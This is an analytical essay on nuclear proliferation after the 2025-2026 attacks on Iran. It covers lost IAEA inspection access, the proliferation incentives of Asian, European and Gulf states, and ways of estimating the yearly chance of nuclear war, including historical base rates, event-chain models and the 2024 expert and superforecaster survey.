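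Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited Iran's nuclear sites almost daily before June 2025. In the quarter before the IAEA board's November 2026 meeting, they visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Elsewhere the agency relies mainly on commercial satellite images, which cannot show how much uranium is underground. It believes that more than 200 kilograms of Iran's uranium enriched to 60% remains at one site. What happened to the rest, up to about 240 kilograms and possibly more than half the total, is even less clear.

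Iran's ambassador says that safe access to the bombed sites is "materially impossible". The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that Grossi has found no technical obstacle. Damage does not fully explain the lack of access, because the agency lists 13 declared facilities that the 2025 strikes did not affect, and in the June 2026 reporting period it could visit only those at Bushehr. The continuing war better explains why it could not visit the others. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that Iran has since argued that it need not accept full monitoring while under threat of American attack. The agency says that a member cannot suspend safeguards under any circumstances.

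In September 2026 the board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, the first time it had done so in 20 years. The 2006 referral led to a series of sanctions. This time Russia and China, which can veto Council resolutions, voted against the referral, so Iran has less to fear from the Council than it did in 2006.

### Whether attacks delay a programme or strengthen the motive

Early estimates of how long the 2025 strikes would delay Iran's nuclear program differed widely. A preliminary American intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months, while Israel believed it was several years (The Times of Israel's *American strikes only set Iran’s nuclear program back by months* (2025)). Trump said the sites were "totally destroyed", Fortune (2025) reported. The estimates may have differed partly because they addressed different questions. A country that has lost its large plants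 might need years to rebuild them but much less time to make one weapon from hidden material.

American intelligence agencies later settled on a middle estimate, a delay of roughly half a year. Before the strikes they thought Iran could build a weapon within three to six months, and afterwards within nine to twelve, according to JNS (2026), a Jewish news agency. In May 2026, after two months of renewed war, the estimate had not changed, according to three people familiar with it who were cited in Reuters' *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability* (2026). The 2026 attacks had concentrated on conventional military targets.

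These figures measure the time Iran would need once its leaders decide to build a weapon, so they don't indicate whether or when the leaders will decide. They also depend on knowing what survived. The strikes reduced Iran's capability, but without inspectors, outsiders know much less about what remains.

The evidence from earlier attacks is mixed. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a historian of the Iraqi programme, concluded that the attack turned a hesitant effort into a determined secret one. Iraq was still working on a bomb when it lost the Gulf War in 1991. Israel also destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and there is no public evidence that Syria rebuilt it. Syria depended on North Korean help and fell into civil war in 2011, while Iraq had money and its own scientists. Iran is more like Iraq because it can train engineers and build centrifuges,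 the machines that enrich uranium.

Iran's leaders now have a stronger argument for a deterrent, because two nuclear-armed states have attacked the country twice in nine months. They also have reason to think that their enemies would discover an attempt to build a weapon and attack again before it succeeded. Staying in the Non-Proliferation Treaty while keeping inspectors out preserves the option of building one and avoids the alarm that a withdrawal notice under Article X would cause. No public evidence shows that Iran has decided to build a weapon. The attacks probably caused a modest delay while strengthening Iran's motive to build one and leaving outsiders with much less information about its program.

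The attacks on inspected Iranian facilities may also influence other governments. At the 2026 treaty review conference, the United States opposed language condemning the attacks, according to *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026). That opposition may lead governments to doubt that accepting inspections would protect them.

### Asian allies

South Korea has the strongest case for a bomb among American allies, because North Korean missiles can now reach American cities and a US president would have to risk those cities to defend Seoul. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said publicly that South Korea might need its own nuclear weapons if the threat grew worse. Three months later he reaffirmed South Korea's commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in exchange for a larger role in discussing American nuclear plans. His successor, Lee Jae-myung, opposes building a bomb.

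About three-quarters of South Koreans supported a national nuclear weapon in a 2025 poll by the Asan Institute, a research group in Seoul. That number overstates the political pressure, because support falls considerably when pollsters mention sanctions or the loss of American protection. South Korea depends on exports and imports its reactor fuel, so sanctions would hurt it far more than they have hurt North Korea. It may still move closer to being able to build a weapon. In November 2025 the United States approved South Korean plans for nuclear-powered submarines and said it would support a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel.

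Japan already has an enrichment plant and owns about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. Since 1967 its governments have promised not to possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them into the country. Late in 2025 an unnamed official in the prime minister's office told reporters that Japan should have its own weapons, and the government quickly said that its policy had not changed. The more serious discussion under Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi was about dropping the third promise, which would let American weapons enter Japan but would not give Japan weapons of its own.

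### European allies, Turkey and Saudi Arabia

Germany renounced nuclear weapons again in the 1990 treaty that allowed its reunification. Friedrich Merz, now chancellor, proposed in early 2025 to discuss nuclear protection with France and Britain, but he did not propose a German bomb. Donald Tusk, Poland's prime minister, told parliament in March 2025 that Poland should seek opportunities related to nuclear weapons, and he was in talks with France. Andrzej Duda, Poland's president at the time, asked the United States to station warheads there. Under all these proposals, the two countries would rely more on other states' weapons for protection, as one would expect of governments that want deterrence without the consequences of breaking the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

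Turkey's interest in nuclear weapons seems to come more from a desire for status. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan complained in 2019 that other states had nuclear missiles while telling Turkey that it could not have them. Turkey has no enrichment plant and would need many years to produce fissile material in secret.

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow as soon as possible, and he repeated the threat in 2023. He may have said this partly to make the United States work harder to stop Iran. Saudi Arabia has money but little nuclear industry, so developing a bomb could take a decade or more if it had to build everything itself.

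Saudi Arabia might have a faster route through Pakistan, with which it signed a mutual defence agreement in September 2025. Pakistan's defence minister suggested that its nuclear capability would be available under the pact, then denied that nuclear weapons were part of it. The published terms do not mention them. The war has made the whole Gulf less safe. In May 2026 a drone damaged electrical equipment at a nuclear power station in the United Arab Emirates, according to Grossi's statement to the board, IAEA (2026). If Iran built a bomb, at least one more state could therefore follow, though probably much later.

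### Nuclear sharing and European deterrence

Nuclear sharing lets allies help deliver weapons they do not own. Analysts place the 100 or so American bombs in Europe at bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. American personnel guard the bombs, but in a war pilots from some of these countries could drop them if the US president authorised it. Kristensen and Korda report that Britain plans to buy 12 F-35A aircraft and rejoin the arrangement, which would give its air force its first nuclear role since 1998, starting in the early 2030s.

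The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear states from transferring nuclear weapons or control over them. NATO argues that its nuclear sharing complies because the United States keeps control of the weapons in peacetime. Many non-aligned governments consider sharing a breach. Russia made the same complaint for years, but in 2023 it announced that it would station its own weapons in Belarus. It now uses the argument it used to reject, saying that it keeps control of them. Russia's new Oreshnik missile, which can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, is also in Belarus.

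NATO's nuclear sharing was partly meant to prevent proliferation. In the 1950s and 1960s American officials worried that West Germany would want its own bomb, and a role in NATO's nuclear planning gave it an alternative. The same reasoning applies to French and British protection today. In July 2025 the two countries declared that they could coordinate their independent nuclear forces and that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response from both. In March 2026 Emmanuel Macron went further, offering European partners a part in French nuclear exercises and the possibility of hosting French nuclear-capable aircraft, but he kept the decision to fire with the French president alone.

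France and Britain have far fewer warheads than Russia, but perhaps enough to deter an attack on Paris or London. Protecting Warsaw is harder, since Russia would have to believe that a French president would risk Paris for it. Charles de Gaulle used the same doubt about American promises to justify building the French bomb. A French promise to protect allies could also change after the 2027 presidential election, because the nationalist opposition rejects sharing the deterrent.

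### Why states build or refrain

The political scientist Scott Sagan gave three explanations in his 1996 article *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* In the first, a state builds weapons because it faces a threat it cannot meet with conventional forces or allies. In the second, scientists, officers or politicians promote the bomb because it serves their own interests. In the third, the bomb is a symbol, and a government may want one to show that it leads a modern power, or refuse one to show that it is a responsible member of the international community.

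South Africa fits more than one of these explanations. It built six bombs while isolated under apartheid and worried about Soviet and Cuban forces in southern Africa. President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction around 1990, after Cuba had agreed to withdraw from Angola. The threat had receded, but the government also expected to hand power to the black majority and may not have wanted to leave it the bombs. Giving up the bombs also helped to end the country's isolation. The timing fits all these explanations, so the case cannot show which mattered most.

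North Korea fits the security explanation best. It has faced American forces since the 1950s and lost much of its Soviet support after 1990. Its leaders have also made the weapons central to their legitimacy at home, so they would have a reason to keep them even if the threat receded. North Korea was weaker than Iran when it left the treaty, but its artillery could immediately bombard Seoul in response to an attack. That helps explain why it built a bomb without suffering the strikes that Iran did.

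The best-known argument against disarmament is based on what happened to Ukraine and Libya. Ukraine inherited about 1,900 long-range Soviet warheads in 1991 and gave them up after Russia, the United States and Britain promised in 1994 to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded on a larger scale in 2022. Libya abandoned its weapons programme in 2003, and rebels supported by NATO aircraft overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011. North Korea's foreign ministry cited Libya that year as a reason not to disarm.

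Neither Ukraine nor Libya gave up a working deterrent. Moscow controlled the launch codes of the warheads in Ukraine, and Ukraine would have needed years and a great deal of money to gain control of them, while both Russia and the United States opposed it. Libya was far from a bomb, and some of its equipment was still in crates. Belarus and Kazakhstan also surrendered Soviet warheads, and nobody has invaded them. But a leader deciding whether to build nuclear weapons may pay more attention to Gaddafi's death than to these facts, and the 1994 assurance to Ukraine did not commit anyone to fight on its behalf.

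Alliance guarantees have a better record of preventing proliferation when the protector also threatens to withdraw them. South Korea started a secret weapons programme in the 1970s after the United States removed some of its troops, but gave it up when Washington warned that the security relationship was at stake. American pressure also ended a Taiwanese programme in 1988. Guarantees did not stop Britain or France, which had the industry and political standing to resist American objections. South Korea is now much richer than in the 1970s, so the same pressure might be less effective.

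### The record of past forecasts

In March 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear states. By 1980 China and Israel had joined the four, India had tested a device, and South Africa was at or near its first bomb, for a total of at most eight. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls the Non-Proliferation Treaty's record in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons impressive by historical standards.

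Kennedy was describing a possibility and arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, so his warning may have helped to prevent that outcome. Estimates from that period relied heavily on which countries could build a bomb. Sweden, West Germany, Canada and others could have built one but chose not to. Later fears of rapid spread had the same fault. Many analysts expected North Korea's 2006 test to push Japan and South Korea into building nuclear weapons, but twenty years later neither has built any.

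Forecasters have also underestimated nuclear programmes. American intelligence agencies expected the first Soviet bomb in the early 1950s, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. The agencies underestimated Iraq's programme before 1991, then wrongly concluded that Iraq had one in 2003. Outsiders judge a state's industrial capacity more accurately than its secret work, and its leader's intentions least accurately.

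North Korea is the only new nuclear-armed state since the Cold War ended. One in 35 years implies a rate of about 3% a year, or a 25% chance of at least one more in a decade. With only one case, the true rate could be several times higher or lower. The estimate also comes from a period when American security guarantees were more reliable and inspectors could visit Iran. A forecaster should therefore adjust it upwards, though it is far below Kennedy's two dozen.

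### Waltz and Sagan on whether proliferation causes war

The influential international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons might make war less likely. Conventional war tempts leaders, he reasoned, because they can hope to win with tolerable losses, but the threat of nuclear retaliation removes that hope even if only a few warheads would survive an attack. On this view, a new nuclear state can deter attack without a large arsenal or clever strategy, as long as its leaders want to survive. In 2012 Waltz applied this argument to Iran, claiming that an Iranian bomb would balance Israel's and probably make the Middle East more stable.

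Sagan answered that the organisations that control nuclear weapons do not always act in their country's interest. Military officers may favour attacking a rival before it becomes stronger. They may neglect the measures that let weapons survive a first strike, or follow routines that cause accidents. New nuclear states could be especially prone to these failures if they have weak civilian control, little money for safety and a hostile neighbour whose missiles could reach them in minutes.

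The absence of a major war between nuclear states supports Waltz's view. India and Pakistan have fought several limited conflicts since both tested weapons in 1998, including one in Kargil in 1999 and another in May 2025, but none became a major war. These conflicts also support Sagan's view, because Pakistan's new weapons may have encouraged its army to cross into Kargil on the assumption that India would not dare to respond fully. Nuclear weapons may therefore prevent large wars while making small ones easier to start, and each small war could escalate.

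Statistical studies have not settled whether nuclear weapons make war between rivals less likely. Robert Rauchhaus found in 2009 that two nuclear-armed rivals were much less likely to fight a major war, though more likely to have lesser clashes. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller revisited the question in 2015 and found no clear reduction in war once they allowed for other differences between the countries. There are too few nuclear rivals, and too few wars between them, for either result to be strong evidence.

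Iran's experience supports Sagan on the danger of the period before a state has second-strike capability. The stability Waltz predicts begins only once a state has that capability, and until then its rivals have a reason to attack. Israel and the United States did so in 2025, when Iran had enriched uranium but no known bomb. If Iran acquired a few warheads, its rivals would still be tempted to destroy them until it could hide or protect them. Waltz's argument might describe the situation twenty years later, but in the meantime the danger would come from both sides having to decide quickly with poor information.

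## Estimating the chance of nuclear war

Waltz and Sagan disagreed about whether the spread of nuclear weapons makes war more likely, but neither estimated the probability of war. People who have estimated it mostly extrapolate from the years since 1945, multiply the frequency of crises by the chance that a crisis escalates, or survey specialists and forecasters. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras, 2019) reports that published estimates range from zero to certainty.

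| Method | Event | Chance per year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record since 1945 | Any nuclear use in war | 0.6% to 1.2% | Ignores the size of the war |
| Chains of events | Full-scale war growing out of a crisis like that of 1962 | 0.02% to 0.5% | Almost no data on how often crises escalate |
| Expert judgement | Nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people | 0.05% to 0.25% | No track record on nuclear war to check |

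### The record since 1945

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. The simplest way to turn that into a forecast is a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something has not happened in n years, the rule puts its chance in the following year at 1/(n + 2). With n = 81, that is 1/83, or about 1.2%.

The 2 comes from assuming that, before any evidence, every yearly probability between 0 and 100% was equally plausible. This is equivalent to adding two imaginary years to the record, one with a nuclear attack and one without. A common alternative, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, gives more weight to probabilities near 0 and 100% and in effect adds half a year of each kind. The chance is then 0.5/82, or about 0.6%. Both calculations use the same evidence, so the twofold difference comes entirely from the starting assumption.

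Counting 1945 as a year with nuclear use would raise Laplace's figure to 2/84, or 2.4%. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025) questions how relevant that case is today. Japan did not know that nuclear weapons existed, so the United States could not have coerced it by threatening to use them.

Without any starting assumption about the risk, the record rules out only high risks. If the yearly chance had been 3.6%, the world would have had a one in twenty chance of going 81 years without nuclear use. A yearly chance of one in a million would fit the record well.

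The rule also doesn't account for how destructive a war would be. Since 1945 nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war, no nuclear war has killed 10 million people, and none has killed a billion. Laplace's rule gives 1.2% for all three events, although the larger ones must be less likely. Estimating the chance of a large war from the chance of any use requires knowing what share of uses would grow into one, and there are no cases of wartime use in a world with several nuclear powers.

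A rough figure for that share comes from the 2024 survey by Williams and colleagues. The median specialist thought that a deliberate nuclear attack before 2030 would raise the chance of a catastrophe by 2045 from 5% to about 20%. Multiplying 1.2% by 20% gives 0.24% a year, close to the specialists' own figure of 0.25%. The match is weak support because the 20% comes from the same specialists, and Jeffreys' assumption would halve the result.

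### How survival biases the record

People can study the historical record only if no war has killed them or destroyed their institutions. Suppose the yearly risk of a major war is either 0.1% or 5%. The chance of 81 years without one is 92% in the first case and 1.6% in the second, so 81 peaceful years would normally favour the lower risk by 59 to 1. But if a major war would kill everyone, all observers would find a peaceful record, however dangerous their world had been. On one view, they could then learn nothing about the risk from that record.

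Philosophers dispute that conclusion, and the bias is smaller for nuclear war anyway, because a war would probably leave many survivors. If there were an even chance that someone would be left to study the record, the 59 to 1 ratio would shrink to about 31 to 1. It would fall below 2 to 1 only if that chance were about one in a hundred. There is practically no bias for the use of a single weapon. The long peace is therefore good evidence that limited nuclear use is uncommon, and weaker evidence about the most destructive wars.

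### Crises and false alarms

Nuclear war has seemed close several times since 1945. According to Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at about one in three. During that crisis Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, refused to agree to fire a nuclear torpedo from a submarine that American ships were harassing.

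On 9 November 1979 an operator mistakenly connected a tape simulating a nuclear attack to the American warning system, as *Science for Peace in the Benefit of Humankind* (2010) recounts. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. In January 1995 Russian radar operators briefly mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack, and President Boris Yeltsin's aides activated the case he would have used to order a launch.

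In *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, Tegmark (2015) writes that nuclear war is most likely to start by accident, including through a misunderstanding, and that it might already have happened without Arkhipov and Petrov. But such incidents can be seen either as narrow escapes or as safeguards working, and the outcome alone does not show which. Petrov's job was to report a warning to his superiors, who would still have had to believe it and order a launch. In 1979 and 1995, officers checked other sensors and found no attack.

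Counting incidents therefore isn't enough to estimate the chance of nuclear war. A Lancet commission on threats to health found 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, or one every three years, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026). If each had a 1% chance of ending in nuclear war, the yearly risk was about 0.33%, and the chance of avoiding war in all 21 was 81%. At 10% each, the yearly risk was 3.3% and the chance of avoiding war was 11%. At one in three, Kennedy's estimate for the Cuban missile crisis, the chance of avoiding war would have been about one in 5,000, so either the typical close call was much less dangerous than Cuba or the world has been extraordinarily lucky.

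False alarms are far more numerous and even harder to interpret. *Science for Peace in the Benefit of Humankind* counts 1,152 between 1977 and 1984, or 144 a year. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a war, the yearly risk was about 1.4%, and the chance of getting through all eight years without a war was still about 90%. Eight peaceful years are therefore much too few to distinguish that risk from one a hundred times smaller.

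### Multiplying along a chain of events

An event-chain model divides the path to war into steps and multiplies their probabilities. In 2008 Martin Hellman, an American cryptographer, applied this method to crises like the Cuban missile crisis. He counted one such crisis in about 50 years, a rate of 2% a year. He then assumed a 10% to 50% chance that a crisis would lead to nuclear use, and a 10% to 50% chance that nuclear use would lead to full-scale war. Multiplying the low figures gives a 0.02% chance of full-scale war a year, and the high figures give 0.5%.

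Hellman bases his first number on a single crisis and his last two on judgement, so the calculation depends on opinion almost as much as a survey does. Its advantage is that a critic can identify exactly which step they dispute. Someone who thinks leaders have learned from 1962 can lower the 2%, and someone who doubts that a limited nuclear war would stay limited can raise the last figure.

In 2013 Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler modelled a narrower danger, a war between the United States and Russia that starts when one side mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. They combined the rate of serious false alarms, the frequency of crises and the chance that leaders would respond by launching. Their estimates ran from roughly a few hundredths of a percent to several percent a year, so even for this one cause of war the highest was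 more than a hundred times the lowest. In 2018 Baum, Robert de Neufville and Barrett extended the approach to 14 scenarios and listed 60 historical incidents, but did not calculate a total probability.

These ranges are wide because the errors in each step multiply. If each of four steps could be wrong by a factor of three, the product could be wrong by a factor of 81 in either direction. The steps also affect one another. Officers are more likely to believe a false alarm during a crisis, when their commanders expect an attack, so multiplying an average alarm rate by an average chance of launch would understate the risk at those times.

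Kwong and colleagues tested how far specialists agree on the individual steps from a crisis to a nuclear attack. At three workshops in 2024, 36 specialists and skilled forecasters considered hypothetical crises in 2029 between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China, in which 25 people had already died. They estimated the chance of each step from the crisis to a nuclear attack on an American state, including a hundred more deaths, a nuclear alert, an adversary's use of a nuclear weapon in the region and American nuclear use. They could also add routes that skipped steps. Their estimates differed enormously, and discussion showed that they disagreed about how escalation works. For instance, many disagreed about whether a nuclear alert would come before or after the first hundred deaths.

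They did generally agree that the most likely first use would be a test or a demonstration, and that the United States would probably not respond with a nuclear weapon. Kwong and colleagues counted any detonation outside a state's own territory as nuclear use, even over empty sea. By that definition, many first uses might kill nobody, which is another reason not to treat the chance of nuclear use as the chance of a catastrophe.

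### The 2024 survey

The largest attempt to measure expert judgement is a study by Williams and colleagues, a joint project of the Forecasting Research Institute and Open Nuclear Network. They interviewed 13 prominent specialists to find the questions on which people disagreed, then recruited participants by emailing 514 specialists and advertising through professional networks. Participants needed at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. Of the 171 people who qualified, 110 completed the survey on risk between March and May 2024, along with 41 superforecasters. A second survey, on policies, followed that summer.

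The main question was about 10 million deaths before 2045. The median participant spent nine hours on the two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words explaining their forecasts. The researchers paid participants for their time and promised prizes for accuracy and good reasoning. They also gave a shorter version to 401 members of the American public.

| Group | Number | Median | Middle half of answers | Median as a yearly chance |
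|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 110 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% | 0.25% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% | 0.05% |
| The public | 401 | 10% | 1% to 35% | 0.51% |

The middle half of the specialists' answers spans a factor of 18, so the median of 5% does not reflect a consensus. The average must be higher than the median. It would be about 6% even if everyone in the top quarter had said exactly 18.5% and everyone else had given the lowest answer possible for their quarter. This difference matters for calculating expected deaths.

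A quarter of the specialists surveyed were born in the United States and 15% in Pakistan, but very few came from East Asia or Eastern Europe, where several of the most likely wars would begin. Most worked at universities or think tanks. Alexander Sorg, a Harvard researcher, presented an article based on the survey at a seminar in October 2025, with the same medians of 5% and 1%, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025). No journal appears to have published the article by late 2026.

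In the 1997 survey, the median estimate of the chance of nuclear use within 50 years was 30% among interested laypeople and 29% among specialists. A 2015 survey asked 50 national security specialists about the chance of a nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War. Williams and colleagues give its median as 5% over 25 years (0.2% a year) in their text but 6.8% by 2030 (0.45% a year) in their table.

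Forecasters may not adjust well for scale. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, or 0.051% a year. Superforecasters in the 2024 survey gave almost the same yearly rate for 10 million deaths, a threshold about 80 times lower. They may have thought that any war that killed 10 million people would also kill a tenth of humanity, or that the world had become safer in two years. It is at least as likely that people struggle to distinguish between very small probabilities.

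### How particular conflicts move the estimate

Williams and colleagues also asked participants how likely various events were before 2030 and how each would change their forecast of catastrophe by 2045. In the table, a war means at least 500 deaths in fighting within one year, and a multiplier of 3 means the participant's forecast would triple.

| Event before 2030 | Specialists: chance | Specialists: multiplier | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: multiplier |
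|---|---|---|---|---|
| War between Russia and the United States | 5% | 3.1 | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| War between Russia and another NATO member | 10% | 3.0 | 5.5% | 1.9 |
| Chinese invasion of Taiwan | 25% | 2.3 | 19% | 1.9 |
| War between China and the United States | 10% | 1.8 | 6% | 2.0 |
| War between North Korea and the United States | 4% | 1.7 | 2% | 2.0 |
| War between North and South Korea | 8% | 1.6 | 3.3% | 1.4 |
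| War between India and Pakistan | 20% | 1.4 | 6.5% | 1.0 |
| Iran acquires a nuclear weapon | 25% | 1.5 | 30% | 1.2 |
| A non-state group acquires one | 1% | 2.0 | 0.3% | 1.8 |

A war involving Russia and a NATO country would raise the specialists' forecast of a catastrophe the most, but an invasion of Taiwan contributes more to the forecast because they consider it much more likely. They put the chance of an invasion at 25%, and an invasion would raise their forecast of a catastrophe from 5% to 11.5%. The chance that both occur is therefore 25% of 11.5%, or about 2.9%.

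Futures with an invasion account for 2.9 of the 5 percentage points, but some of those catastrophes would have happened without the invasion, perhaps in a war between India and Pakistan. The other 2.1 points come from futures without an invasion, which have a 75% chance of occurring, so the risk in those futures is 2.1/0.75, or about 2.8%. Learning for certain that China would not invade before 2030 should lower the forecast from 5% to about 2.8%, a drop of 2.2 points. The same calculation with the superforecasters' figures lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.8%.

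Repeating this calculation for all nine rows and adding up the results gives about 10.4 percentage points for the specialists, about twice the 5% the rows should account for. One reason is that the events overlap. An invasion of Taiwan might well lead to war between China and the United States, and a single catastrophe that followed would count in both rows.

Multiplying medians adds a separate problem, because the median answers to two questions usually come from different people. Suppose three specialists put the chance of an invasion at 10%, 25% and 50%, and the chance of catastrophe after an invasion at 12%, 2% and 10%. The medians, 25% and 10%, multiply to 2.5%. But multiplying each specialist's own two answers gives 1.2%, 0.5% and 5%, with a median of 1.2%. In the real survey, the number of respondents also differed between questions. Only 36 specialists gave a usable answer on how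 an invasion of Taiwan would change the risk, compared with 110 on the overall risk.

The survey's figures for nuclear use are inconsistent for the same reason. The median specialist gave a 1% chance of a deliberate attack before 2030 and a 1.3% chance of one launched in the mistaken belief that an attack was already under way. At that rate the two would total about 8% by 2045, so more than half of all such uses would have to kill over 10 million people to produce a 5% risk of catastrophe. Yet the same survey implies that only about 15% to 20% of them would lead to a catastrophe. The 5% fairly summarizes what specialists said when asked directly, but it does not follow from the other medians.

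The multipliers also reflect more than the effect an event would have on the risk. Williams and colleagues asked how participants would change their forecasts on learning that an event would happen. An invasion of Taiwan might raise their forecasts partly because it would reveal that Chinese leaders were more willing to take risks than they had thought. The median participant would not change the forecast after an accidental explosion, and about 15% would lower it, arguing that the shock would push governments to act.

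Participants divided the risk of where a catastrophe would begin fairly evenly among five rivalries: Russia and NATO, which received the largest share, China and the United States, the two Koreas, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran. Specialists who chose to answer questions about Korea gave it a median of 28%, compared with 20% among the others, the only statistically significant regional difference. People may see more danger in the conflict they study, or they may understand it better.

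### Why specialists and superforecasters differ

Superforecasters earned that name by accurately forecasting questions that usually resolved within months. They tend to start from how often something has happened before and then adjust, which leads to low estimates for an event that has never happened. Panellists in Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Webinar Recap* (2025) attributed superforecasters' success to structured reasoning and careful calibration, meaning that events they call 10% likely happen about one time in ten. The panellists also noted that superforecasters are usually rewarded for accuracy. Specialists, by contrast, may suffer far more professionally for underestimating a catastrophe than for overestimating it.

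Specialists may also have chosen to work on nuclear danger because they already considered it serious. Those at campaigning organisations tended to give higher forecasts than those in government, although the sample was too small to rule out chance. Forecasts did not vary significantly with experience.

Forecasters who are well calibrated on short-term questions may not be well calibrated on nuclear war. Kwong and colleagues point out that forecasters would need many nuclear attacks and near misses to calibrate themselves. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent track records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon in London during the following month. The highest estimate was about four million times the lowest.

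Specialist knowledge has also helped with long-range forecasts. In *Long range subjective probability*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that could not be fully checked until 2022. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which states would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The generalists were not superforecasters, so the study does not settle whether specialists or superforecasters are right about the chance of nuclear war.

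As another check, Williams and colleagues asked participants to predict the median specialist's answers. Superforecasters guessed the specialists' forecast of catastrophe better than specialists did, but specialists did better on questions about events before 2030. The third of specialists who were worst at guessing their colleagues' forecast of catastrophe gave a median forecast of 25% themselves, far above the rest. This suggests that some very high estimates came from people who wrongly assumed their colleagues agreed with them, but knowing what others think is only weak evidence of being right.

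Skilled people disagreed widely about the nuclear risk in autumn 2022, when Russia was losing ground in Ukraine. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) collected their forecasts because a nuclear war would delay AI development. In October, a forecasting team called Samotsvety gave a 16% chance that Russia would detonate a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year. Six weeks later, Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, gave 5%. Tegmark put the chance of an imminent global nuclear war at 17%, whereas Samotsvety gave 1.6% for nuclear war spreading beyond Ukraine within a year. Professional forecasters working for the prediction site Metaculus had put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war starting in 2022 at 0.35%, according to Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*.

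No attack came, but every one of these forecasts had rated that the likelier outcome, so the result doesn't show which was most accurate. American intelligence agencies reportedly estimated a 50% chance that Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces surrounded his troops at Kherson. Russia withdrew the troops across the river that November, before they were surrounded, so the forecast was never tested. Bunn's slides give the condition as a threat to Crimea, an example of how easily people repeat a percentage without keeping track of its condition.

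### Whether deterrence makes even 1% too high

Some superforecasters thought 1% was far too high, and a quarter of the whole group gave 0.15% or less, which is at most about one chance in 14,000 a year. Participants with low forecasts argued mainly that deterrence works, and they also cited better safety mechanisms. Nuclear states have accepted painful defeats without using their weapons, as the United States did in Vietnam and the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan. Killing 10 million people would probably require attacks on several large cities, and even a leader desperate enough to fire one weapon would have strong reasons to avoid that.

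This argument is persuasive about a deliberate, unprovoked attack, but less so about a leader who is losing a war and believes that one small nuclear strike would force the other side to stop, or who thinks an attack is already on its way. Bunn lists both among the reasons a leader might strike first. Deterrence depends on what leaders believe about each other, and crises are most dangerous when those beliefs are wrong.

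The estimate depends heavily on how dangerous the Cuban missile crisis was. At the superforecasters' yearly rate, the risk over 81 years would be roughly 4%. Anyone who thinks the Cuban crisis alone had more than a 4% chance of killing 10 million people must believe that the average risk since 1945 was higher than the superforecasters' current estimate. Kennedy's estimate of one in three would put that average above 0.4% a year. Kennedy may have exaggerated, and he was guessing at the chance of any nuclear war, not just one that killed 10 million people. But anyone defending a figure well below 1% has to argue either that the crisis was much safer than its participants believed or that such a crisis is now much less likely.

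The second argument has some merit. Washington and Moscow installed a hotline in 1963 and have avoided direct combat ever since. But nine states now have nuclear weapons, up from four, and in May 2025 India and Pakistan fought what Bunn calls the first large-scale aerial combat, with missile and drone strikes, between nuclear-armed states. The deterrence argument is a reason to doubt the 5% figure, but the evidence is too thin to support one far below the superforecasters' 1%.

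### Forecasts after the Iran war

No survey on the scale of the 2024 study has followed the expiry of New START or the attacks on Iran in 2026. *How realistic are the fears of World War III?* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports a February Politico poll in which 46% of Americans, 43% of British and French respondents and 40% of Germans thought a world war was likely within five years. These percentages are the shares of people who find war likely, not the probability that the average respondent assigns to it.

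The column itself, from May, calls the chance of such a war within five years "very, very small". In the wars in Ukraine, Iran and Lebanon, only the attackers have nuclear weapons, and they can inflict enormous damage without using them. This is a good reason not to count each of these wars as a step towards nuclear catastrophe, but another nuclear power might join in. In October, an editorial accompanying the Lancet commission's report also described the likelihood of nuclear war as low, without giving a number.

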